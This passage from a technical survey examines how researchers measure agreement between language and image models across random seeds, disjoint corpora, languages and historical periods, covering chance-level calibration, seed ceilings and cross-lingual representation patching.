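To find the chance level, a researcher can keep both sets of representations and shuffle which inputs are paired, so that, for example, A's "dog" goes with B's "truck" and A's "wolf" with B's "ship". Each shuffle preserves the overall shape of both sets but destroys any correspondence between them. The toy example has 120 possible pairings, and both scores average 0.25 across them. The overlap of 0.2 between A and C is therefore slightly below chance.

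The spread of the shuffled scores matters as well as their average. A fifth of the pairings between A and C match "ship" with "ship", and every one of these has a CKA of at least 0.88, however it mixes up the other four words. Gröger and colleagues therefore use a high threshold $\tau$, typically one that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. They turn an observed score $s$ with a maximum of 1 into

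$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If $s$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

Shuffling matters most for models with many dimensions, meaning many numbers per representation. In these models, the representations of unrelated inputs tend to be nearly at right angles, so their inner products are close to zero. The large values in the table are then mainly on the diagonal, which holds the inner product of each representation with itself. Two such tables look alike because both have large diagonals, and shuffling the inputs leaves the diagonals in place.

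*From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of CKA over all shuffles. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two models spread the inputs, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.10 if each model has 100 effective dimensions and about 0.49 if each has 500. This matters in practice because Gröger and colleagues' re-examination of the Platonic hypothesis used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, and some representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were pairs. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and has a chance level of zero.

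For $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, the chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the number of dimensions. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%. Because chance depends on the number of inputs, raw overlaps can be misleading. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, the median overlap between image models and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images with $k$ fixed at 10. Chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

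### Searching for the best layer

A model computes a representation at each of its layers, often several dozen, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond. So researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. If each comparison between unrelated layers had a 5% probability of passing some threshold, the probability that at least one of 100 independent comparisons passed would be over 99%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances for a high score.

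Gröger and colleagues account for the search over layers by applying one shuffle to all layers of a model, searching for the best score again, and repeating this many times, so that the null distribution includes the search. Correcting each comparison separately doesn't do this. Their method creates a different problem for CKA, because chance levels vary between layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even though the best match may be elsewhere. A real match between two layers with few effective dimensions can therefore lose much of its score because other layers have higher chance levels.

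### Strict and lenient criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle* orders tests of agreement by strictness. One test is stricter than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the order starts with all distances between inputs, followed by the distances up to a common scale, which determine CKA, then the ranking of all distances from shortest to longest, and further down, each input's set of nearest neighbours. Each determines the ones below it, but not the reverse. For example, if one model stretched long distances more than short ones, every input would keep its neighbours, but CKA could fall.

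The nearest neighbours in toy models A and B match exactly, but the models fail any strict test of CKA. Two researchers could therefore compute their scores correctly and still disagree about whether the models have the same structure, if one used only neighbour overlap and the other only CKA. This difference in measures partly explains why Gröger and colleagues disagree with Huh and colleagues about whether models converge on a common geometry or only on common neighbourhoods.

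Criteria used in practice allow some error, so CKA is not always the stricter test. Models A and C would pass a requirement that CKA exceed 0.9 but fail almost any requirement on neighbours. Strictness also depends on the tolerance, the number of neighbours and inputs, and the choice of layers.

*From Plato to Aristotle* tested whether models differ only by stretching, which would mean they agree on which things are closer together than others. It compared 136 pairs of an image model and a language model. After a straight-line fit between the two models' squared distances, allowing any order-preserving curve explained at most about a further 0.1% of the discrepancy in the typical pair. Nearly all the remaining difference was disagreement that no such stretching could remove.

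### A null removes only the cause it was built to remove

Shuffling removes the agreement that any two sets of representations with the same shapes would have, but not the similarity already present in the inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that two networks with random parameters can get a high CKA because pictures that resemble each other as raw data stay close together in both networks. Shuffling the pictures would break this shared structure, so the true pairing could score higher than the shuffled ones even though neither network had learned anything. The paper adjusts for the similarity of the raw inputs, after which the random networks look much less alike.

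The same limit applies to answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models. Part of this came from questions about extremely large or small quantities. Removing the linear trend with magnitude lowered the correlation to 0.69, so much of the shared error remained. An audit of the answer key flagged only 5.5% of the questions, so mistakes in the key were not the main source either. Neither check identified the cause of the remaining shared error.

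That study also found apparent agreement caused by differences between prompts. Errors in repeated answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, correlated at up to 0.65 even after the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question. Some runs had used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run shared its bias. Once the researchers subtracted the average for each question within each run, the correlations across all models were between -0.01 and 0.03.

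None of these scores shows why models agree. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models estimated how well reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. The estimates of 19 models correlated negatively with the student data, yet many of these models agreed with one another. They tended to give higher ratings to harder questions and to questions with longer passages, although in the student data harder questions separated students less well. Correcting for chance would not remove this agreement, because the models shared a rule of thumb, whatever its source.

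## Do models agree when only the random seed or the sample of documents differs?

Even two runs of one program on the same documents do not agree completely, so their level of agreement is a ceiling for comparisons between models, just as the chance level is a floor. Some of the disagreement between models trained on different corpora may therefore have nothing to do with the corpora. Researchers can measure that part by changing only the seed.

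### Ten seeds on one corpus

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the seed by assembling ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the Pile, an English collection of about 300 billion tokens. The seed changed the starting parameters, the data order and how the training program joined documents into long sequences, so the same document could have different neighbours in two runs.

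Cohen's kappa measures how much the runs' answers agree, with 0 at the chance level and 1 for complete agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, and it stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If two runs each choose all four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

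Accuracy had barely begun to rise when agreement peaked, so the early peak doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same facts. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answer by default. Agreement then fell as the models learned more.

Two of the ten seeds at 410 million parameters also led to unstable training runs, which had sudden spikes in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs at that size, 17 include at least one of these two, so a ceiling estimated from a single pair could easily be too low.

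Van der Wal and colleagues also report that representations are stable across seeds, but their evidence is indirect. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read properties such as part of speech or topic from a model's representations, and the probes did about equally well whatever the seed. Probes could do equally well on two runs that arrange their inputs differently, so this result doesn't supply a ceiling for similarity scores such as CKA.

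### When the runs converge and on which words

A multiple-choice answer shows only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, instead compared the probabilities that the PolyPythias models give to every possible next token. If $p$ and $q$ are two models' probabilities after the same stretch of text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

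$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

is zero when the models give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases during training.

| Training steps | What the models learn | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing: all tokens remain about equally probable | Barely changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
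| 256 to 2,000 | First uses of context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Better use of long contexts | Rises slowly in larger models, stays roughly level in the smallest |

The models got better at predicting real text throughout, even while those trained from different seeds were growing less alike. This is possible because models can be wrong in different directions. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Two models that both give the first word a probability of 90% agree perfectly. If one then moves to 70% and the other to 30%, both become more accurate, but they no longer agree.

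In the last phase, agreement rose faster among larger models, while the smallest ended with about as much agreement as they had at the start. The effect of size might be even stronger than these results suggest. Fehlauer and colleagues used only five of the ten seeds, and one of the five is an unstable run at the largest size, which may have lowered the agreement they measured there.

Models trained with different seeds converged on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on infrequent tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. Many facts depend on a name or another uncommon noun, so a change of seed can cause disagreement on the words researchers would examine when comparing training corpora.

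All of these results come from models with at most 410 million parameters. Agreement rose with size, so the ceiling is probably higher for today's much larger models, but we can't tell from these runs how much higher.

### How seeds limit agreement between corpora

Seed pairs set a precise limit on how often models from two corpora can match. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run on corpus A gives answer $i$ to a question, and $q_i$ the probability that a run on corpus B gives it. If the runs are independent, two runs on A match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, two runs on B with probability $\sum_i q_i^2$, and one run on each with probability $\sum_i p_iq_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

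$$\sum_i p_iq_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

The inequality also holds for averages over many questions. If two models that differ only in seed match 81% of the time when trained on corpus A and 64% when trained on corpus B, a model trained on A and a model trained on B can match at most $\sqrt{0.81\times0.64}=72\%$ of the time.

To see where the 72% comes from, suppose runs on A give one particular answer with probability 0.9, runs on B give it with probability 0.8, and all other answers vary so much that they almost never match. Two runs on A then match with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, two runs on B with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and one of each with probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. Both corpora favour the same answer, and the match rate is below 100% only because training is random.

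An observed rate of 70% across the corpora would be close to the ceiling, which would mean that changing the corpus made almost no difference, even though the rate is 11 percentage points lower than for A's own seed pairs. A rate of 50% would be too low for seeds alone to explain.

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves a general version of this bound, which also covers average scores such as neighbour overlap and CKA. The proof requires independent runs. Two models that start from the same parameters or receive their data in the same order can exceed the bound. If the ceiling is meant to apply to a whole source of text, such as the web, each run in a seed pair also needs its own sample of documents, since sharing one sample can raise their agreement.

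The bound can fail when near-matches count as agreement. Suppose runs on A estimate a quantity as 10 half of the time and 20 the other half, while runs on B always estimate 15. Any two estimates within 5 of each other count as a match. Two runs on A then match half of the time and two runs on B always match, so the formula gives a ceiling of 71%. But a run on A always matches a run on B. For numerical estimates and similarity thresholds, seed pairs are therefore a useful comparison, but they don't set an upper limit on agreement between A and B.

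### Two image models with no photograph in common

Changing the documents is a harder test than changing the seed. The clearest experiment of this kind used pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained denoisers, networks that take a picture with random noise added and estimate the clean picture. Diffusion models generate new images by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from pure noise.

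The researchers removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and drew two sets with no picture in common. They repeated this for set sizes from one picture to 100,000 and trained one network on each set. Then they started both networks in each pair from the same noise and compared the faces that came out.

With 1 to 100 training pictures, each of the two networks produced a nearly exact copy of a picture from its own training set, so their outputs showed different people. With 1,000 pictures, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any picture in either set. At that size, each network also removed noise from new pictures as well as it did from its training pictures.

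Copying can't explain this agreement, since the networks had no training photographs in common and their output didn't match the ones they were trained on. However, agreement on a new face doesn't show that the networks had learned the true distribution of faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish between variance, which is how much the result depends on the particular training set, and bias, which is how far the typical result is from the truth. The experiment shows that variance almost disappears, but two networks could still converge on the same wrong function.

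The same paper gives evidence that the networks' design contributes to the match. The denoisers work by keeping certain wave-like patterns that follow the contours in a picture and suppressing everything else. These patterns suit photographs well, but when the researchers trained denoisers on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better, the networks still partly relied on the wave-like ones. Two networks of this kind would therefore tend to resemble each other even where the patterns they both use fit the data poorly.

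Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with the same range of set sizes and reproduced the main result. They found similar results for two other training objectives. They then made a stricter comparison by starting the networks from real photographs with a little noise added, instead of from pure noise. For each photograph, they measured how closely the directions of the two networks' changes matched, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions.

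With heavy noise, the two networks, each trained on 100,000 pictures, moved the noisy picture in almost the same direction. At the lightest noise level, the similarity was only 0.55. The networks had evidently learned the same broad structure of a face but not the same fine detail. In this experiment, at least, they disagreed where neither had learned the task well. With very light noise, a network's output was further from the clean picture than its input had been.

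### Disjoint samples of text

In *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, Krishna (2026) ran a small comparable experiment on text. Krishna drew pairs of corpora from each of three collections: short stories (TinyStories), Wikipedia paragraphs (WikiText-103) and news articles (CNN/DailyMail). The two corpora in a pair had no story, paragraph or article in common. Each corpus contained between 512 and 2,048 chunks of 64 tokens, so even the largest had only about 131,000 tokens.

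The models were transformers that fill in hidden tokens, with about 5 million parameters each. The two models in each pair had the same starting parameters, seed and number of training steps, so only the training corpus differed. Krishna hid about half the tokens in 128 new chunks and measured disagreement as the average squared distance between the two models' probabilities for the hidden tokens.

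| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in disagreement from 512 to 2,048 chunks | 73% | 82% | 80% |
| Disagreement at 2,048 chunks: different documents, same seed | 0.0504 | 0.0344 | 0.0112 |
| Disagreement at 2,048 chunks: same documents, different seed | 0.0281 | 0.0138 | 0.0052 |
| Improvement over predicting from token frequencies alone | 20.8% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

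If disagreement were ordinary sampling noise, four times as much text would reduce it by 75%, and the actual reduction was close to that. As with the faces, the particular sample mattered less as samples grew. For the seed control in the third row, Krishna retrained one model of one pair with another seed. Changing the seed alone produced 40% to 56% as much disagreement as changing all the documents. These percentages are rough because there was only one retrained model per collection, but they suggest that without a seed control, researchers would attribute too much of the disagreement to the documents.

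Low disagreement can be misleading. The news models in the last row agreed most closely, but they were hardly better than a predictor that ignores context. They may have agreed mainly because they had learned so little, much like the PolyPythias runs at step 1,000.

The same problem affects a simpler predictor that Krishna tested, which predicts hidden tokens by counting which tokens occur within two places of each other. From 512 to 2,048 chunks, disagreement between these predictors fell by only between 5% and 39%. In contexts it has rarely seen, such a predictor falls back on overall token frequencies, and Krishna gave both members of a pair the same frequencies. When text was scarce, the predictors agreed partly because they shared this default. With more text, each had better counts, which reduced disagreement, but each also relied less on the shared default, which partly offset that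 reduction.

Two features of the design make the result for the transformers less clear. All models trained for 12,000 steps of 16 chunks each, so a model with 512 chunks trained on each one about 375 times, and a model with 2,048 chunks about 94 times. Longer training increased disagreement in every condition, so the smaller corpora may have produced more disagreement partly because of this repetition. The shared starting parameters also came from a model that Krishna had already trained on a third sample from the same collection, so the two models had some training text in common even though their own corpora were disjoint.

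### Which words 67 models attend to

Released models allow a comparison at a much larger scale, though with less control. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, examined attention in 67 open models with up to 117 billion parameters. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and a higher weight means a larger influence.

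For 850 documents, the researchers computed how much attention each part of the text received in each model, averaged over the whole model. They adjusted for position in the document, which affects how much attention a token receives, and then computed the rank correlation between models. The correlation is 1 when two models rank the parts of a document in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

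| Pairs of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters, different seeds | 0.900 |
| Same family, different size | 0.889 |
| Same architecture, different lab | 0.788 |
| Different lab and data | 0.755 |
| Two models on two different documents (control) | 0.014 |

Models from different labs, trained on different data, have a correlation of 0.755, which is 84% of the correlation between models that differ only in seed. This agreement is high, and the control shows that it is specific to the particular document. However, the labs' corpora may overlap heavily, so the 0.755 doesn't show how much agreement would remain without shared documents.

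The 0.900 isn't a ceiling for all 67 models either. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to a pair of models requires the seed agreement of both, and labs seldom train a large model twice. Seed agreement also changes with model size. When Maiorca and colleagues compared each PolyPythias run with the average of the other nine, the correlation rose from 0.781 at 14 million parameters to 0.949 at 160 million. At 410 million it was slightly lower, 0.942, possibly because of the two unstable runs.

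Some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaningful text. The researchers also tested artificial documents made of one repeated sentence, random strings of the four DNA letters, or rows of random symbols. Two models had an average correlation of 0.41 on these, compared with 0.76 on natural documents. Random strings describe nothing in the world, so this part of the agreement presumably comes from how models treat particular tokens or from their similar construction.

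Architecture seems to explain little of the remaining agreement. Pairs with the same architecture from different labs scored only 0.033 higher than pairs with different labs and data, less than the typical variation within either group. Maiorca and colleagues offer another explanation. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, two models with nearly the same next-token predictions must also respond similarly to changes in each input token. Attention tracks this sensitivity fairly well in their tests, so models might attend to the same words simply because they have all learned to predict similar text, whether or not that text is accurate.

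A better comparison would train several seeds on each of several corpora, so that every pair of corpora had its own ceiling. Collections of models with this structure exist, including DataDecide. But the attention census has repeated runs on only one corpus, the Pile, and the seed studies never compare runs across corpora.

### What splitting one source leaves in place

Dividing a source into disjoint samples removes agreement that depends on particular documents. It does much less to remove agreement on common misconceptions, because these will almost certainly appear in both samples. If a false claim occurs in $m$ documents, and an experimenter assigns each document to one of two samples by tossing a coin, the probability that all $m$ end up in the same sample is $2^{1-m}$, which is 25% for three documents and 0.2% for ten.

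The same goes for biases in how people put the source together. Both halves of CelebA show celebrities, so both networks learned from the same selection of people. If every photograph had carried the same watermark, both networks would presumably have reproduced it and agreed just as closely. Two samples of CNN and Daily Mail articles likewise reflect the choices of the same two newsrooms.

Even the documents can be less separate than they appear. Krishna checked for exact duplicates, which doesn't rule out paraphrases, and divided the Wikipedia text by paragraph because the data didn't mark where articles began. The two corpora could therefore contain different paragraphs of the same article. Removing shared claims as well as shared documents requires corpora written by different people, for example in different languages.

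## Do models trained on different languages or in different centuries agree?

English and Chinese corpora share almost no sentences and mostly have different authors. If a model trained only on English and a model trained only on Chinese still arrange their inputs similarly, shared documents can't be the reason. But the same claims can appear in both corpora, because people translate texts between the languages.

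### One language per model

Zhou and colleagues tested this with the Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on a single language. They chose nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish), which form 36 pairs. The nine models have the same design but separate vocabularies and corpora. Most of the results come from the largest versions, which have 125 million parameters and were each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text.

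Each model received the same sentences in its own language, from standard collections of translations. To represent a sentence, the researchers averaged the representations of its tokens, giving later tokens more weight because a model computes them from more of the sentence. On one collection, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 across the 36 pairs of models. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one language's sentences so that they no longer lined up with their translations. For individual words, CKA was 0.38 with the translations matched and 0.03 with them shuffled.

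Zhou and colleagues tested whether stray English in the other corpora could explain the match by running a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each corpus. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were English, or about one megabyte in the largest training sets. The smallest Goldfish models learned from five megabytes, so one megabyte of English is unlikely to account for the match. But such a program can't detect translated content, because it classifies a Chinese translation of an English article as Chinese.

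Agreement rose as the amount of training text increased from 5 megabytes to 10, 100 and 1,000. The models trained on 100 megabytes or more also have about three times as many parameters as those trained on less, so the rise from 10 to 100 could be due to the extra text, the extra parameters or both. Agreement also rose in the other two steps, where only the amount of text changed.

CKA fell as the grammars of the two languages grew less alike, with a rank correlation of -0.64 between CKA and syntactic distance. English and German scored 0.82, for example, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Facts about volcanoes don't depend on word order, so this pattern suggests that something besides the facts shapes the models' arrangements. However, speakers of languages with similar grammar often live near each other, translate each other's books and write about the same events. CKA also fell with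 geographic distance (-0.44) and with distance in the language family tree (-0.37), and Zhou and colleagues don't try to separate these influences. The 36 pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would, since each model appears in eight of them.

Training two models per language from different random seeds would show how much changing the language reduces agreement. The nearest substitute in the study is a comparison of models trained on different amounts of text in the same language, such as 1,000 and 100 megabytes of English. These pairs agreed more closely than the corresponding pairs trained on different languages, so language makes a difference.

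### Larger models and a stricter baseline

The Goldfish models might agree because they share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. It ranged from 0.61 between the Chinese and Polish models to 0.84 between the English and Portuguese models.

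This makes the Goldfish models' shared design a less likely explanation, but all five larger models are still transformers that predict the next token. The English and Chinese ones have the same architecture. The Polish one uses the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, and if it also started from Qwen's parameters, it had already learned from other languages. The result doesn't depend on the Polish model, though, because leaving it out raises the average to 0.76.

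As with pictures, shuffling doesn't correct for similarity already present in the inputs. For example, a long sentence usually has a long translation, so two networks could arrange sentences similarly partly because of length. Untrained networks are a better baseline here because they respond to length but have learned nothing about meaning.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three BERT-type models, which learn to fill in hidden words, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. Untrained networks served as the baseline. Using about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince* in each language, the researchers rotated one model's representations to fit another's on half of the sentences, then correlated the two sets on the other half. By this measure, the models converged only slightly. The correlation was on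 average 0.115 higher than for untrained networks, and 0.154 higher in the layers that matched best.

### Rotating one model's representations into another's

CKA can show that two arrangements are similar without showing how to get from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues looked for a map between them and allowed it only to rotate or reflect. Suppose each row of $X$ is the English model's representation of a sentence, and the same row of $Y$ is the French model's representation of its translation. The researchers found the matrix $W$ that minimises

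$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W^\top W=I.$$

The condition on $W$ lets the map rotate the whole cloud of sentences but not stretch it or move one sentence relative to another. For each pair of languages, the researchers fitted $W$ on four fifths of about 5,000 translated sentences and tested it on the rest. After they rotated one model's representation of a test sentence, the nearest representation in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Maps that could also stretch the cloud did worse, at about 81%.

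Even so, the rotated representations are far from exact copies. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining error at the eighth layer was 79% to 93% as large as the representations the map was meant to reproduce. The search still works because this error is spread thinly over many directions, and sentences differ little along most of them, so the correct translation usually remains the nearest. The imprecise match may help explain why Zada and colleagues found such low correlations.

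### Moving a country from an English model to a German one

The patching test asks whether a German model can use what an English model has computed. Take France and Japan as an example:

1. The English model processes "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its representation of "France" at every layer.
2. They apply the rotations already fitted on translated sentences, without any further training.
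3. The German model processes "Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist". At the position of "Japan", the researchers replace its representations with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer to the last.
4. They check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than it did before.

Thirty countries give 870 such combinations, and the new capital became more probable in 85% of them. Using the German model's own representation of the new country raised the rate to 98%, which serves as a ceiling. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the English representations gave about 50%, and unrotated English representations did worse than that. Across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese recipient models, the rotated English representations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with ceilings of 76% to 98%.

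These rates use the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the rate for German is 79.7%. The table gives the results at that layer for all seven kinds of fact that Zhou and colleagues tried.

| Fact | Combinations | German model's own representation | Rotated English representation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
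| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotated representation beat the random vector every time, although for composers the difference is within the margin of error. However, the criterion for success is weak. Zhou and colleagues count any rise in the probability of "Paris", even from 1% to 2%, although they write that the patch flips the German model's prediction. A patch that made every capital more probable would also count as a success. They had this problem with a map that could stretch the representations. It often raised the probability of the original capital more than that of the new one, and they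 left it out of the main results.

It's also unclear what information the patch transfers. It may transfer only which country the sentence is about, with the German model then producing "Paris" from its own training. Or the English model's representation of "France" may already include "Paris" at the later layers. In the first case, the patch would favour "Paris" even if the English model had learned that the capital was Lyon. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing facts on which the two models give different answers.

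### What corpora in different languages still share

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can come to match because of the structure of language and the world it describes. Their results make it hard to attribute the match to identical documents. But the nine corpora may well contain translations of the same novels, scriptures and news reports, and encyclopedias in many languages cover the same countries, chemical elements and football clubs. All nine also reflect what interests people enough to write about.

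Brain recordings by Zada and colleagues are some evidence of this human contribution. People listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French in a scanner. A mapping from an English model's representations to the brain activity of English listeners also predicted the activity of people listening in the other two languages, though slightly less well. If speakers of different languages understand a story in similar ways, models could inherit some of their similarity to each other from the people who wrote their training text, whether or not those people describe the world correctly.

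To test the effect of translated text, Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentences placed next to their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. By the end of training, the similarity between a model's representations of English and Finnish sentences was about the same in all four models. A similarity score based on correlations peaked near 0.7 in each, well above its value for an untrained model or shuffled sentences. The translated pairs may have sped up the matching early in training, and they somewhat reduced the number of neurons that respond mainly to one language.

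Models evidently don't need to be trained on a sentence paired with its translation to represent the two similarly. But this doesn't rule out translated content as a cause of the match in Zhou and colleagues' study. For all four of Leino and Tiedemann's models, 5% of the training text came from the collection of translations, so even the model without pairs was trained on sentences from it. Each model also learned both languages with one set of parameters and one vocabulary, whereas the Goldfish models shared neither. A cleaner test would remove translated content, which is practical only with an invented world and artificial languages.

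### Similar arrangements and different answers

Two models can have closely matching representations and still disagree about what is true. A Chinese model and a Japanese model might both place a disputed island near "fishing" and "navy" but name different countries as its owner. Sentences that contradict each other also tend to share a topic and most of their words, so a model may place them close together whichever one its answers support.

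The Goldfish models are poor candidates for comparing answers directly because they have little of the knowledge needed to answer. Even when the researchers gave the German model its own representation of a different book or play, the probability it assigned to the right author rose in only 54.5% of cases.

Large assistants from Chinese and American companies can answer, but they aren't trained on separate corpora. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as close relatives, since all of them learn from the web, either directly or through other models' output.

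Any two capable models should agree on the boiling point of water, so their agreement on it reveals little about the cause. Asking who owns a disputed island is more informative, because Chinese and English texts often describe such disputes differently. But if a Chinese assistant and an American one gave different answers, the cause might be post-training, in which a company may teach its assistant how to handle political subjects. Comparing strictly monolingual models that are large enough to know the facts and have had no post-training would avoid both this problem and the mixing of languages in training data.

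### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also separate corpora by date, since the modern web couldn't have influenced text written in 1900. Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books in Harvard's library. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on old texts in classical Chinese, and Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained one on old texts in Polish.

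| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion |
| Talkie | 260 billion tokens of English, up to the end of 1930 | 13 billion |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese, intended to end before 1840 | 983 million |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish, 1800–1918 | Up to 349 million |

Keeping later text out of a historical training corpus is difficult. Libraries often date a journal by its first issue, and Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a later volume of such a series. Talkie also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Liu's first attempt at dating Chinese books treated the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the name of a sixth-century dynasty. The corrected corpus still includes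 at least four books that appear to date from after 1840. When a model with such leaks agrees with a modern model, the shared answer may come from text that the cutoff was supposed to exclude.

Most tests of these models measure surprise, meaning how low a probability a model assigns to a text. Luo and colleagues measured it on short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise shortly before its cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, stayed fairly flat. Kocur found that the largest Polish model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period, a gap that two modern Polish models didn't show.

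Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to the modern model Qwen2.5-7B, Lüshi-1840's surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Liu then trained two smaller models of identical design, one with later court records and one without. The increase was 16% with the records and 33% without them, and the two models began to diverge at events from the 1820s, where the added records start. The models' predictions depended on the periods their sources covered, which is also why Lüshi-1840's effective cutoff is nearer 1820 than 1840.

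These results confirm that old and modern models differ about things that only later text describes, as every explanation of agreement would predict. They provide less evidence about matters that both could have learned. Even if two models assign the same overall probability to a text about such matters, that doesn't show they agree, because they can still predict quite different words.

### Do old and modern models give the same answers?

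Talkie allows the best-controlled comparison, because Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

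*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scored both models on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. A model's choice was the answer it gave the highest probability. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie was right 44.0% of the time and its web-trained twin 34.1%. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the rates were 39.5% and 18.2%.

Two models must differ on at least as large a share of the questions as the gap between their accuracies, so the twins agreed on at most 90.1% of the questions of knowledge and inference and at most 78.7% of those with missing text. The accuracies don't set a useful lower limit on agreement, because the two models could have been right on entirely different questions.

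Two models could also disagree on this test without disagreeing about the facts, because the wording suits only one of them. The right answer is the one that fits the period, and some of the other options are wrong only because their style is too modern. Luo and colleagues rewrote some multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

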